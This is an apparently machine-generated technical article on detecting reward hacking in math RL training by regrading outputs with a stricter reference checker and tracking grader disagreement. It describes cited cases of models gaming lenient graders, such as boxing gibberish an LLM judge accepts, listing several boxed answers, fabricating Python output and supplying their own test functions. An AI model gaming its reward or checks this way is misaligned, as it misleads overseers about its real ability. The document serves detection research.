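# Regrading Math RL Outputs with a Stricter Checker to Detect Reward Hacking

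## How math answers are graded during RL, and where a grader can be too lenient

Reward hacking occurs when a system in training raises its measured reward without getting better at the intended task. In reinforcement learning (RL) on math problems, the reward comes from an automatic grader, usually a short program that compares a language model's final answer with a stored correct one. If that program also accepts some wrong answers, the model can learn to produce those instead of learning mathematics. One way to look for this is to regrade the same outputs with a stricter checker that doesn't affect the reward, and track how often the two graders disagree as training continues. The meaning of a disagreement depends on how each grader reaches its verdict.

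### From a verdict to a change in the model

The setting goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by two independent researchers, trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and its popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The training data are problems, each with a gold answer, the stored correct one. For each problem the model samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts. The training verifier, meaning the grader whose verdict is the reward, gives each rollout a 1 or a 0. The most common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares every rollout with the others in its group:

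$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the size of the group, and $A_i$ is the advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

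If the verifier accepts one rollout out of eight on a hard problem, that rollout gets an advantage of about +2.5 and the other seven get about −0.35 each. On an easy problem where seven of the eight pass, each accepted rollout gets only about +0.35. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) does.) A wrong answer that the verifier accepts therefore gets a large advantage on a problem the model mostly fails, because it is often the only accepted answer in its group. In that preprint's 36 main runs, which trained a small model against seven LLM judges, exploitation occurred only on hard problems.

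*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines the training objective as the probability that the verifier accepts a response, averaged over problems and sampled responses. An accepted response counts as 1 in that average whether or not it is correct, so GRPO reinforces any response the verifier accepts, including wrong ones.

A lenient grader can lead to reward hacking only if the model sometimes produces the wrong answers it accepts, because RL can't reinforce responses that never occur. Lyu and colleagues ran an ordinary model against a judge with known loopholes and found only 5 loophole responses among 76,800 samples, and no exploitation. A grader can therefore be too lenient without the model learning an exploit, which is a way of getting wrong answers past the grader.

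### One response, four stages

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit by an independent researcher, describes a math verifier as a program that extracts a piece of the text, normalises it and compares it with the gold answer. For example, if a probability problem has the gold answer 1/2 and a rollout ends a page of reasoning with "so the probability is \boxed{0.5}", the verifier would extract 0.5, normalise it and compare it with 1/2. The box is a LaTeX command that many training prompts ask for. Some teams add a language model as a fourth stage.

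Extraction means finding the final answer in the model's output. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a documentation page for the company's RL environment library, recommends taking the last final-answer marker, so that the grader doesn't pick up a value from the intermediate reasoning. It also recommends counting braces, because a simple pattern stops at the first closing brace inside a boxed fraction. The DAPO grader in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* by default looks for "Answer:" and keeps the last match. Our rollout never wrote "Answer:", so this grader rejects it, which is unfair unless the prompt asked for that word. Math-Verify, Hugging Face's open-source grading library, is more lenient. According to a copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms, it tries patterns from the most specific answer format to the most general, and when there are several matches, it tries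 the last one first.

Normalisation removes differences that should not matter, such as dollar signs, stray spaces, thousands separators or a final full stop. After normalisation, the rollout's answer is 0.5 and the gold answer is 1/2.

The grader then tests whether the two answers are equivalent. They differ as strings, but a numeric comparison passes them if the program can turn "1/2" into a number. A symbolic comparison also passes them. It converts both into algebraic expressions, usually with the open-source library SymPy, and checks whether they are equal, so it also matches pairs like $x(x+1)$ and $x^2+x$. Graders used in practice run these tests in sequence, starting with those that take the least compute. The grader in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) parses the extracted answer with Math-Verify, accepts it if the resulting string matches the gold answer, and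 otherwise calls Math-Verify's full comparison.

Rule-based checks still reject some equivalent answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem. They are the same angle, but as bare numbers they are about 1.57 and 90. "3 hours" and "180 minutes" fail to match for a similar reason. A language model that is given the context can match them, so Huang and colleagues built a hybrid grader in which a model rechecks every answer the rules reject.

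### Errors a model can learn and errors it cannot

A false positive is a wrong answer that a grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. The effect of either error on training depends heavily on whether it is random or systematic, a distinction made in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026).

A random error depends on nothing except whether the answer is right, as if the grader flipped a coin after reaching its verdict. Say it accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones at rate $\rho^-$. A wrong answer then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a correct one earns $1-\rho^-$, so correctness is still worth

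$$(1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, a correct answer receives on average 0.7 more reward than a wrong one, instead of 1 more. The training signal is weaker but still favors correct answers, and Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random errors mostly slow learning down.

A systematic error depends on some feature of the problem or the response, such as a keyword, a format or the size of the number. The model can learn to trigger or avoid the error, so error rates can change during training even when the grader stays the same. Avoidance is usually harmless. When Egashira and colleagues made their verifier reject correct answers in one common LaTeX format, the model dropped the format and kept learning arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi likewise cite models that learned to append a box to satisfy Math-Verify.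 Systematic false positives are the dangerous kind because they reward the model for being wrong in a particular way.

### Where leniency gets in

Each stage of the pipeline can be too generous by itself, and the stages invite different exploits. (Outside mathematics, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) turned this into an experimental design, with seven degraded verifiers that each corrupt exactly one stage of the reward.)

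A grader can be too lenient if it extracts answers loosely. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a single-author preprint, Ray (2026) wrote a deliberately buggy math verifier that takes a number from anywhere in the response. It accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring an explicit final-answer marker cut that to 28, a check for contradictory final answers removed none of the remainder, and a tight numeric tolerance removed them all. These responses came from templates and Ray trained no language model, so the counts reflect the mix of templates, not how models behave. A LessWrong post, *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument*, reports a comparable result for real model text. An extractor that looked for the gold number anywhere in the response accepted 192 of 500 completions from a small model on grade-school problems, and 57 of those 192 had a wrong final answer. These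 matches were accidental, since small numbers often appear in the working.

The obvious way to exploit a grader that accepts any match is to offer several answers, for example by boxing three different values or listing every plausible integer before settling on one. One code sample in NVIDIA's documentation does compare every extracted candidate with the gold answer and passes the response if any one matches. A model could plausibly learn to list answers under such a rule, but this is hypothetical. The documented extraction exploit involves a flaw planted in the grader. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepts every unboxed answer, and the model was exploiting it from step 150, after about 300 accepted samples.

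Normalisation causes errors when it deletes characters that carry meaning. Removing commas correctly turns 18,000 into 18000, but it also turns the pair "1,2" into 12. A routine that strips all punctuation, which is normal for trivia questions, would turn 1/2 into 12 and −5 into 5. Misreading the gold answer is arguably worse, since the grader then accepts whatever matches the misreading. The Skywork team found that parsing a gold answer directly could alter the expression, so they wrapped it in a box first. Exploits of this stage are also hypothetical. The misreading documented in *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), a study of math problems with images, made the grader too strict. One trained model's score appeared to fall to 6.9% on a test set, but the entire drop came from a parser bug triggered by the model's habit of writing "Final answer: A."

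Numeric tolerance can make a grader accept wrong answers that are close to the correct one, such as an off-by-one answer to a counting problem. Xin tested a grader that treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. It rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers where the gold answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 where it was 10,000 or more, because an error of 1 is then at most 0.01% of the gold answer. With a tighter tolerance of one part in a million, the value in NVIDIA's sample code, off-by-one answers still pass once the gold answer reaches about a million.

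Xin did no training, but Egashira and colleagues did, using a planted rule that accepted any answer within a fixed relative error of the true sum. The share of wrong answers accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. The model had learned to get close, and the reward gave it little further incentive to get the sum right. Planted flaws can also be unrelated to closeness. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a model learned to attach a negative sign to its answer because that triggered a loophole in the reward.

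Symbolic comparison can also be too lenient. If a problem asks for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, a response could box the unevaluated expression, and a library that evaluates whatever it parses would find it equal to the correct answer, 79.637. This example is also hypothetical, but according to SourcePulse's *Math-Verify by huggingface*, a third-party summary, the Math-Verify library deliberately treats some comparisons asymmetrically, such as those between an inequality and an interval, to prevent reward hacking.

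Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to judge whether answers are equivalent and used it as the fallback in their hybrid grader. The judge accepted a lone "{" or gibberish as correct, a flaw nobody had planted, and the model being trained learned to produce these instead of solutions. Because the fallback checks only answers that the rules rejected, it can only raise a score from 0 to 1. The hybrid grader therefore keeps every false positive from the rules and adds the judge's own.

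### What strictness costs

Requiring an exact match in a fixed format would reject many correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer problems from the dataset Big-Math-RL-Verified. They collected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based grader. Two language models then regraded these responses, and both agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, although the paper's abstract reads as if it were a share of all responses. Prime Verifier usually rejected correct responses because of words in the answer, formatting, or notation such as an interval in place of an inequality.

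In GRPO, if a group contains correct answers and the verifier rejects all of them, every reward is 0 and so is every advantage, which wastes the computation spent on that group. Xu and colleagues give an example from early training in which Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for 50% of problems, while regrading with a language model found none for only 35%. The computation spent on the difference, 15% of the problems, was therefore wasted because the verifier rejected correct answers. Wrongly rejecting a correct rollout does more harm in a group where the verifier accepts other answers, because the rejected rollout gets a negative advantage and training pushes the model away from it.

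Their remedy, TinyV, is a small language model that rechecks answers rejected by rule-based graders. It improved pass rates by up to 10% on their benchmark of hard-to-verify problems. Huang and colleagues also report that rule-based graders miss more correct answers as the model being graded gets stronger, so developers will likely have more reason to loosen graders as models improve. Developers therefore often make a training verifier lenient on purpose, but they base that choice on outputs the model produced before training, so it may not suit the outputs the model produces later.

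### Stricter in what respect?

A reference checker is a second grader, meant to be stricter, that regrades the same outputs but does not set the reward. The three kinds in use are strict rules, which require a fixed format and a near-literal match, symbolic libraries such as Math-Verify or SymPy, and LLM judges, which are language models that compare the response with the gold answer. No single ranking from strict to lenient exists, because a checker can be strict at one stage and loose at another. The table shows how three simple graders would treat four responses when the gold answer is 1/2.

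| Response | Exact string, last box only | Symbolic equality, last box only | Exact string, anywhere in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes 1/2 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Boxes 0.5 and never writes 1/2 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Concludes "it is 1/2", without a box | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Mentions 1/2 on the way, then boxes 1/3 | rejects | rejects | accepts |

Exact match on the last box is the strictest of the three graders on these responses, but it gives a false negative on 0.5. The other two can't be ranked by strictness, because symbolic equality is more lenient about the answer's form and the text search is more lenient about where the answer appears. If the text search is the training verifier and the symbolic grader is the reference checker, the two disagree on the fourth response, which is a real false positive, but also on the third, whose answer is right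 but unboxed.

Real graders can be careful in one respect and lenient in another. Math-Verify checks algebra carefully, but when Ray replayed 100 constructed responses through it, it accepted all ten in which the gold value appeared in prose without a marked final answer. A SymPy-based grader that required a marked answer rejected those ten and still accepted all 40 correct responses, though it could parse fewer formats. Ray calls Math-Verify's result a mismatch with his own stricter contract, which is fair because whether an unmarked answer deserves credit depends on what the task asked for.

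A reference checker can therefore expose an exploit only if it is strict at the stage where the exploit works. A response that lists five candidate answers can pass even under a tight tolerance, and requiring a single boxed answer doesn't catch a wrong value such as 10,001 that a loose tolerance accepts. Results also depend on how the checker is configured. Xin compared two configurations of Math-Verify, one that extracts LaTeX and one that extracts plain expressions, on pairs of gold answers and mathematically identical rewrites. The two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs.

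## What the disagreement between two graders measures

The training record of an RL run can't show how many wrong answers the training verifier accepted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this for a monitor that has every prompt, response, reward and gradient, but no other information about correctness. The verifier returns the same rewards whether all the accepted responses are correct or half of them are wrong, so any alarm goes off equally often in both cases. A reference checker provides some of the missing information by giving a second verdict, which may also be wrong. Several measures count how often the two verdicts differ, and these measures can move in opposite directions on the same run.

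### Four cells and three rates

Regrading puts every rollout into one of four cells:

| | Reference checker accepts | Reference checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Training verifier accepts | $a$ (both accept) | $b$ (disputed acceptance) |
| Training verifier rejects | $c$ (only the reference checker accepts) | $d$ (neither accepts) |

With $n$ rollouts in total, the mean training reward is $(a+b)/n$ and the mean reference reward is $(a+c)/n$. Three measures of disagreement follow:

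$$\text{reward gap} = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \text{disputed share} = \frac{b}{a+b} \qquad \text{apparent false-positive rate} = \frac{b}{b+d}$$

The reward gap is the difference between the two graders' mean rewards. The disputed share is the fraction of accepted rollouts that the reference checker rejects. The apparent false-positive rate has the same numerator, but its denominator is all the rollouts that the reference checker rejects. It is called "apparent" because a real false-positive rate would divide by the number of answers that are actually wrong.

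For the same reason, a disputed acceptance isn't always a false positive. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives one example that is a false positive and one that isn't. A model asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50, produced a string of empty boxes. An LLM judge accepted this and a rule-based checker did not. On a probability problem with the gold answer 448/15625, the model boxed 0.028672, which is equal but fails an exact match. If the more lenient grader is the training verifier, both responses go in cell $b$, but only the first is wrong.

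Here is a hypothetical run in which a reference checker regrades 1,000 rollouts from each of two checkpoints:

| | Step 100 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept ($a$) | 420 | 450 |
| Only the training verifier accepts ($b$) | 30 | 130 |
| Only the reference checker accepts ($c$) | 20 | 10 |
| Neither accepts ($d$) | 530 | 410 |
| Training reward | 45% | 58% |
| Reference reward | 44% | 46% |
| Reward gap | 1 point | 12 points |
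| Disputed share | 6.7% | 22.4% |
| Apparent false-positive rate | 5.4% | 24.1% |

All three measures rise steeply. Accepted rollouts increased by 130 and disputed ones by 100, so disputed acceptances account for 77% of the increase in training reward, compared with 22.4% of the total.

Is the model getting worse at mathematics, or is it just collecting reward it hasn't earned? *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a condition for telling these apart. Let $p$ be the fraction of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ the fraction of those that are wrong. (The paper calls $q$ the hacked share. The disputed share is an estimate of it, with the reference checker's verdict in place of the truth.) The fraction of responses that are both accepted and correct is $p(1-q)$, and its rate of change is

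$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p(1-q) = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q$$

Rising acceptance raises correctness and a rising hacked share lowers it, so reward can go up while correctness falls if $p\,\dot q$ is larger than $(1-q)\,\dot p$. The hypothetical run hasn't reached that point. With 580 accepted rollouts, cell $a$ would fall back to its old value of 420 only if 160 of them (27.6%) were disputed. By the reference checker's grades, the model is still improving, but much more slowly than its reward is rising.

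The paper's own language-model experiment produced much more hacking. The task was to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of test responses and 2.2% were correct, so about 98% of the accepted responses were hacks. The exploit was easy to learn because the model had already seen it in fine-tuning examples before RL.

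### How each measure can mislead

The reward gap subtracts one kind of disagreement from the other, so the two cancel when they are equal. If the training verifier alone accepted 100 rollouts and the reference checker alone accepted another 100, the gap would be zero even though the graders disagreed on a fifth of the sample. Partial cancellation is common in practice. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, the LLM judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 correct ones. It misgraded 249 outputs, or about half, but its mean reward was only 17.4 points too high because the two kinds of error partly cancelled.

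The gap can also widen for a reason unrelated to leniency. In the worked example it grows by 11 points, one of them because cell $c$ shrinks from 20 to 10. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* addresses this by measuring both a signed gap and an absolute gap, which averages the size of the difference regardless of direction. With accept-or-reject verdicts, the absolute gap is $(b+c)/n$, so it rises from 5% to 14% in the example.

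A large gap isn't necessarily harmful, either. In that paper's experiments on training models to explain the decisions of access-control software, a verifier with an outdated copy of the rules ended up scoring responses more than 0.3 below their true reward. The models trained on it still finished within the range of the runs with an exact verifier. The training method compared rollouts within a group, as GRPO does, so the low scores mattered little as long as better responses still scored higher.

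The disputed share has a different weakness. It can fall while the number of disputed acceptances rises. Suppose the run continues to step 700 and the cells are now 750, 150, 10 and 90. There are 20 more disputed acceptances than at step 400, but the share has dropped from 22.4% to 16.7% because the model solves many more problems correctly. The share also ignores the bottom row of the table, so it gives no information about correct answers that the training verifier rejects.

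The apparent false-positive rate can rise for the opposite reason, because fewer wrong answers remain. Suppose that after step 100 the model learns to solve 360 of the 530 rollouts that neither grader accepted, and nothing else changes. The cells are then 780, 30, 20 and 170. There are still 30 disputed acceptances, but the apparent false-positive rate has risen from 30/560 (5.4%) to 30/200 (15%). The disputed share has fallen from 6.7% to 3.7%, and the gap has stayed at 1 point. Someone who plotted only the apparent false-positive rate might well stop a healthy run.

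That rise does suggest a systematic error, though. Egashira and colleagues point out that random errors keep a verifier's false-positive rate constant throughout training. A grader that accepted 5.4% of rejected answers at random would accept about 11 of the last 200, but this one accepted 30. The error could occur only on certain problems that the model hasn't solved yet, such as those with large gold answers under a loose tolerance, so the rise doesn't show that the model has learned to trigger it.

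A published rate is easy to misread without its denominator. The 168 wrong answers that the LLM judge accepted are 33.6% of all 500 outputs, and Gupta and Joshi repeat this as "33.6% false positives". At least 81 of the outputs were correct, so at most 419 were wrong, and the judge accepted at least 40% of the wrong ones. It is better to report all four counts (correct and wrong answers, accepted and rejected) so that readers can compute whichever rate they want.

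### Why the change matters more than the level

Two graders usually disagree before the model has learned any exploit, as even two configurations of Math-Verify did in Xin's audit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* attributes the 500 outputs above to a base model, which suggests that the judge was that lenient before any model had trained against it. A disputed share of 20% at one checkpoint is therefore hard to interpret on its own. If the run started at 20%, the most likely explanation is a standing difference between the graders, but if it started at 3%, something changed during training that needs explaining.

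Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) plotted their results this way in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used medical and science questions rather than mathematics, and their training verifier was a language model that checked each response against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the verifier had newly credited since the last checkpoint and computed the share that all three models on a stronger panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Science was worse at both the start and end of training, but medicine worsened more, by 26 points against 12.

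With a stronger training verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend, so substantial disagreement can persist for a whole run without growing. The growth under GPT-4o-mini seemed to reflect a real problem, since the medical model's score on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

A code-generation result described in Gupta and Joshi's survey supports the same point. Leaky test suites accepted some incorrect programs and inflated the training reward, but the amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow over 800 steps and held-out accuracy was unaffected. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting false-positive and false-negative rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

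A low false-positive rate at the start of training is only weak evidence that the final model will be good. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of their planted tolerance rule by keeping only one side. This produced fewer false positives at the start but a worse model at the end, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The starting level does matter in one respect, because a model that already produces many accepted errors has more of them to reinforce. In simulations with simple policies, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* found that correctness improved along with reward when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning. A run that starts from a checkpoint with an established exploit may therefore show high disagreement that changes little during training,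 so the change alone would understate the problem.

### Where the increase occurs

An exploit should leave a particular kind of output behind, which makes it useful to break the disputed acceptances down by the form of the final answer. In the worked example they grew from 30 to 130, which could happen in very different ways:

| Form of the final answer | Step 100 | Step 400, uniform rise | Step 400, concentrated rise |
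|---|---|---|---|
| Single integer | 12 | 52 | 14 |
| Fraction or decimal | 9 | 39 | 10 |
| Algebraic expression | 6 | 26 | 8 |
| Several boxed values | 3 | 13 | 98 |
| Total | 30 | 130 | 130 |

In the uniform case, every form grows by the same factor, which suggests a cause that affects all outputs alike. For instance, the reference checker might be timing out more often, with the software counting each timeout as a rejection. In the concentrated case, 95 of the 100 additional disputed acceptances contain several boxed values. The model has almost certainly learned to write its answers that way, and the training verifier presumably accepts a response if any one box is right.

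Concentration shows the developer which outputs to read, but it doesn't prove an exploit. The table would look just as lopsided if the 98 had been correct decimals that a strict reference checker failed to match with fractions. Reading a couple of dozen of these outputs will usually show whether there is an exploit.

The pattern may be in the response as a whole rather than in the answer itself. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the model had to name the features that determined a decision, and one of the training verifiers couldn't penalise unnecessary ones. Over training, the average number of features named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. The responses got shorter in both runs, so a check on length would have missed the padding. When Egashira and colleagues made their verifier accept any output containing the word "python", the model started writing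 Python code followed by a made-up output, and boxed the number from that output. An analysis by answer form would have found only ordinary decimals, so it is worth sorting responses by their overall style as well as by the distance between the answer and the gold answer.

There is also evidence that a fairly uniform rise can be real exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of verifier mistake, such as crediting a two-part criterion when only one part was present. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, even as their number grew under the weak verifier. These categories describe the verifier's mistakes, not the responses, so the result doesn't rule out a pattern in what the model wrote. I would not rule out reward hacking just because the increase is spread evenly over one set of categories.

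### Right answers reached by invalid reasoning

Two graders that check only the final answer will both accept a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which happens to give 1/4. The paper's annotators sorted such solutions from a small RL-trained model into six types. The most common was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$. In another type, called Miracle Steps, the correct result appears after a derivation that doesn't lead to it.

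These rollouts land in cell $a$, where none of the three measures counts them as disagreement, and there may be many of them. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a flawed positive as a rollout whose answer matches the gold answer although at least one step is logically invalid. They used the language model Qwen3-32B as the judge and found that flawed positives made up 20% to 40% of correct rollouts across three models. When they trained one model with RL on math problems, its accuracy rose steadily while the flawed fraction stayed at around 30%. In the worked example, 30% of cell $a$ at step 400 would be 135 rollouts, slightly more than the 130 disputed acceptances.

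Whether a correct answer with flawed steps counts as an error depends on what the reward is for. Gupta and Joshi note that it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, and Mang and colleagues use the term in that sense. This choice greatly affects the results. Their model trained on final answers found the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts for 57.9% of problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The figure was 26.7% when a Gemini model also had to approve the reasoning.

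Counting answer errors and reasoning errors together makes a learned answer exploit harder to see. Suppose the reference checker is an LLM judge that also rejects the 30% of cell $a$ with flawed reasoning. The disputed share in the worked example then rises from 34.7% to 45.7%. The rise is 11 points instead of nearly 16 and starts from a much higher level. The result also depends more on the judge, since Ding and colleagues found that many models were too critical and objected to things like unsimplified fractions. A developer who cares about both kinds of error can ask the judge for separate verdicts on the final answer and the reasoning, and keep a table for each.

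## Which outputs to regrade, and how many

Most published error rates for verifiers come from a fixed set of outputs, as Gupta and Joshi point out, but a model's outputs change during training. In one result from their survey, a verifier without a gold answer rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once a stronger model was writing them. Regrading only old outputs could therefore miss an exploit. The developer needs to run the reference checker on fresh outputs from each checkpoint, and has to decide which problems the model should answer and how many of the answers to regrade.

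### Training batch, fixed set and held-out problems

Regrading the rollouts in the current training batch takes the least extra work, because the model has already written them and the training verifier has already graded them. They are on-policy (sampled from the current checkpoint), and they are the outputs that GRPO is about to reinforce or discourage. Egashira and colleagues estimated their error rates this way, from the 256 rollouts (four per problem) they generated at each step. But the problems differ from step to step. If a later batch contains more problems with large gold answers, a loose numeric tolerance will cause more disputed acceptances even if the model hasn't changed. Averaging over neighbouring steps removes some of this noise, but it doesn't help when the training schedule moves from easy problems to hard ones.

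Before the run starts, the developer draws a fixed set of training problems at random, and every checkpoint answers them with the prompt and sampling settings used in training. Differences between checkpoints then come from the model or from sampling noise. Because the model also trains on these problems, the set can reveal errors tied to a single problem, such as a gold answer "1,2" that the training verifier misreads as 12.

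Held-out problems, which the model never trains on, show whether an exploit carries over to new problems. Both the training grader and the strict grader have to grade them, because held-out accuracy under the strict grader can look fine while the exploit spreads. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, an October 2026 preprint, Li, Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on LeetCode programming problems with a weak verifier that ran a test function supplied in the response. They counted a response as a hack if it passed this verifier but failed the problem's real tests. In three baseline runs, which penalised only the hacks found by strict checks on randomly chosen groups of responses, hacks rose from 14.9% of held-out responses to between 49% and 62%. With their proposed method, hacks fell to 0.3% or less, yet held-out accuracy under the real tests was within 1.5 points of the baselines,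 probably because the hacks had replaced answers that would have failed anyway.

The difficulty of the held-out problems also affects how often the two graders disagree. On the hardest third of another held-out set, 31.8% of responses from those three runs were hacks, compared with 1.9% on the easiest third. The model attempted the exploit, supplying its own test function, in over 90% of responses to both. But its solutions to the easy problems were usually correct as well, so a held-out set of only easy problems would have shown almost no disagreement.

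Comparing the three samples narrows down the cause:

| Where disagreement grows | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Training batch only | Later batches contain different problems |
| Batch and fixed set, but not held-out problems | The errors belong to particular training problems, or the held-out problems are too easy or lack the relevant answer form |
| Fixed set and held-out problems, but not the batch | The current batches happen to be easier |
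| All three | The model has learned a general exploit, or a new answer format that the reference checker handles badly |
| Held-out problems only | The held-out gold answers have a form that one of the graders misreads |

The best-documented errors tied to particular problems come from code. In the single-author preprint *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 Python problems. One group of runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Most of the false positives came from certain problems, and their share was 43.8 points higher on problems flagged beforehand as leaky than on clean ones. On held-out problems, the models trained with the leaky tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained with the larger set. Zhang graded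 the held-out programs only with the larger set, so the result shows that the leak did little harm to ability, but not how many wrong held-out programs the original tests would have accepted.

Zhang flagged the leaky problems with little compute by sampling 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counting those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts correlated at 0.80 with the amount of wrongly rewarded code on each problem during training. This is some evidence that audits done before training can be useful, at least when the errors already exist in the base model and don't grow. A developer could do the same with math answers and include enough of the flagged problems in the fixed set. But an audit before training can't find exploits that the model hasn't discovered yet.

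### Counting only newly accepted answers

The disputed share at a checkpoint mixes recent changes with disagreements that were there from the start. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two in their rubric experiments by counting only newly credited criteria. Every 25 iterations the model answered the same 300 test prompts in each domain, and three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the responses. For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, let $N_{ik}=1$ if the training verifier credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_{ik}=1$ if all three judges reject it. With $w_{ik}$ as the weight of the criterion in the reward,

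$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}}$$

Under the weak medical judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65%. By the end of training, nearly two thirds of the credit the model had gained since the previous checkpoint was for criteria that all three judges rejected. The estimate is conservative because approval from one judge is enough to exclude a criterion from the count.

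The medical result held up in repeat runs with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, which both started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. However, each configuration had only one training run, and the judges whose verdicts define exploitation can be wrong. They had a fairly small lead over GPT-4o-mini, the weak training verifier, when both were compared with medical experts on a separate set of responses. The judges' unanimous verdict scored 80.5 out of 100 for agreement with the experts and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, using macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight.

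For math, a problem would count as newly accepted if the training verifier accepts the model's answer at this checkpoint but rejected its answer at the previous one. The rate is the fraction of newly accepted answers that the reference checker rejects. This adaptation is untested, and it would need many more problems. The rubrics had about 26 criteria per prompt, so 300 prompts gave close to 8,000 verdicts per checkpoint, while 300 math problems give only 300. If a tenth of those are newly accepted, the rate is computed from 30 answers, and an estimate of 40% would have a 95% interval of about ±18 points. With 3,000 problems, the interval would shrink to about ±6 points.

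Chance also produces newly accepted answers. A model that solves a problem half the time will go from a rejected answer to an accepted one in a quarter of all comparisons, even if it has learned nothing in between. The developer can measure this baseline by sampling one checkpoint twice and computing the rate of newly accepted answers between the two sets. Only a rate above the baseline suggests that the model has learned something. Reading some of the answers the strict reference checker rejects also helps, because newly accepted answers may well be in a new format, which the checker could wrongly reject.

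### How many outputs

If a fraction $p$ of outputs has some property, such as being a disputed acceptance, an estimate from $n$ independent outputs has a 95% interval of about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a true rate of 5% and 1,000 outputs, this is ±1.4 points. A sample of that size is realistic (a GPT-4o regrading of one math run used 1,000 queries). It is enough to detect a rise from 5% to 15% but not one from 5% to 6%, because the difference between two such samples has an interval of ±2 points. For the disputed share, $n$ counts only accepted outputs. A model whose answers pass 58% of the time must write about 1,700 responses to get 1,000 accepted ones, although the reference checker can skip the rejected ones.

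The formula assumes independent outputs, and eight rollouts of one problem are not independent. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (k-1)\rho$$

Here $k$ is the number of rollouts per problem and $\rho$ is the correlation between two rollouts of the same problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, estimated $\rho$ at 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56) from 24,998 groups of eight responses to math problems, written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With $k = 8$, the design effect is 4.71, so eight rollouts carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

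| Outputs regraded | Equivalent independent outputs | 95% interval around a rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 problems, one rollout each | 1,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 125 problems, eight rollouts each | about 210 | ±2.9 points |
| 1,000 problems, eight rollouts each | about 1,700 | ±1.0 points |

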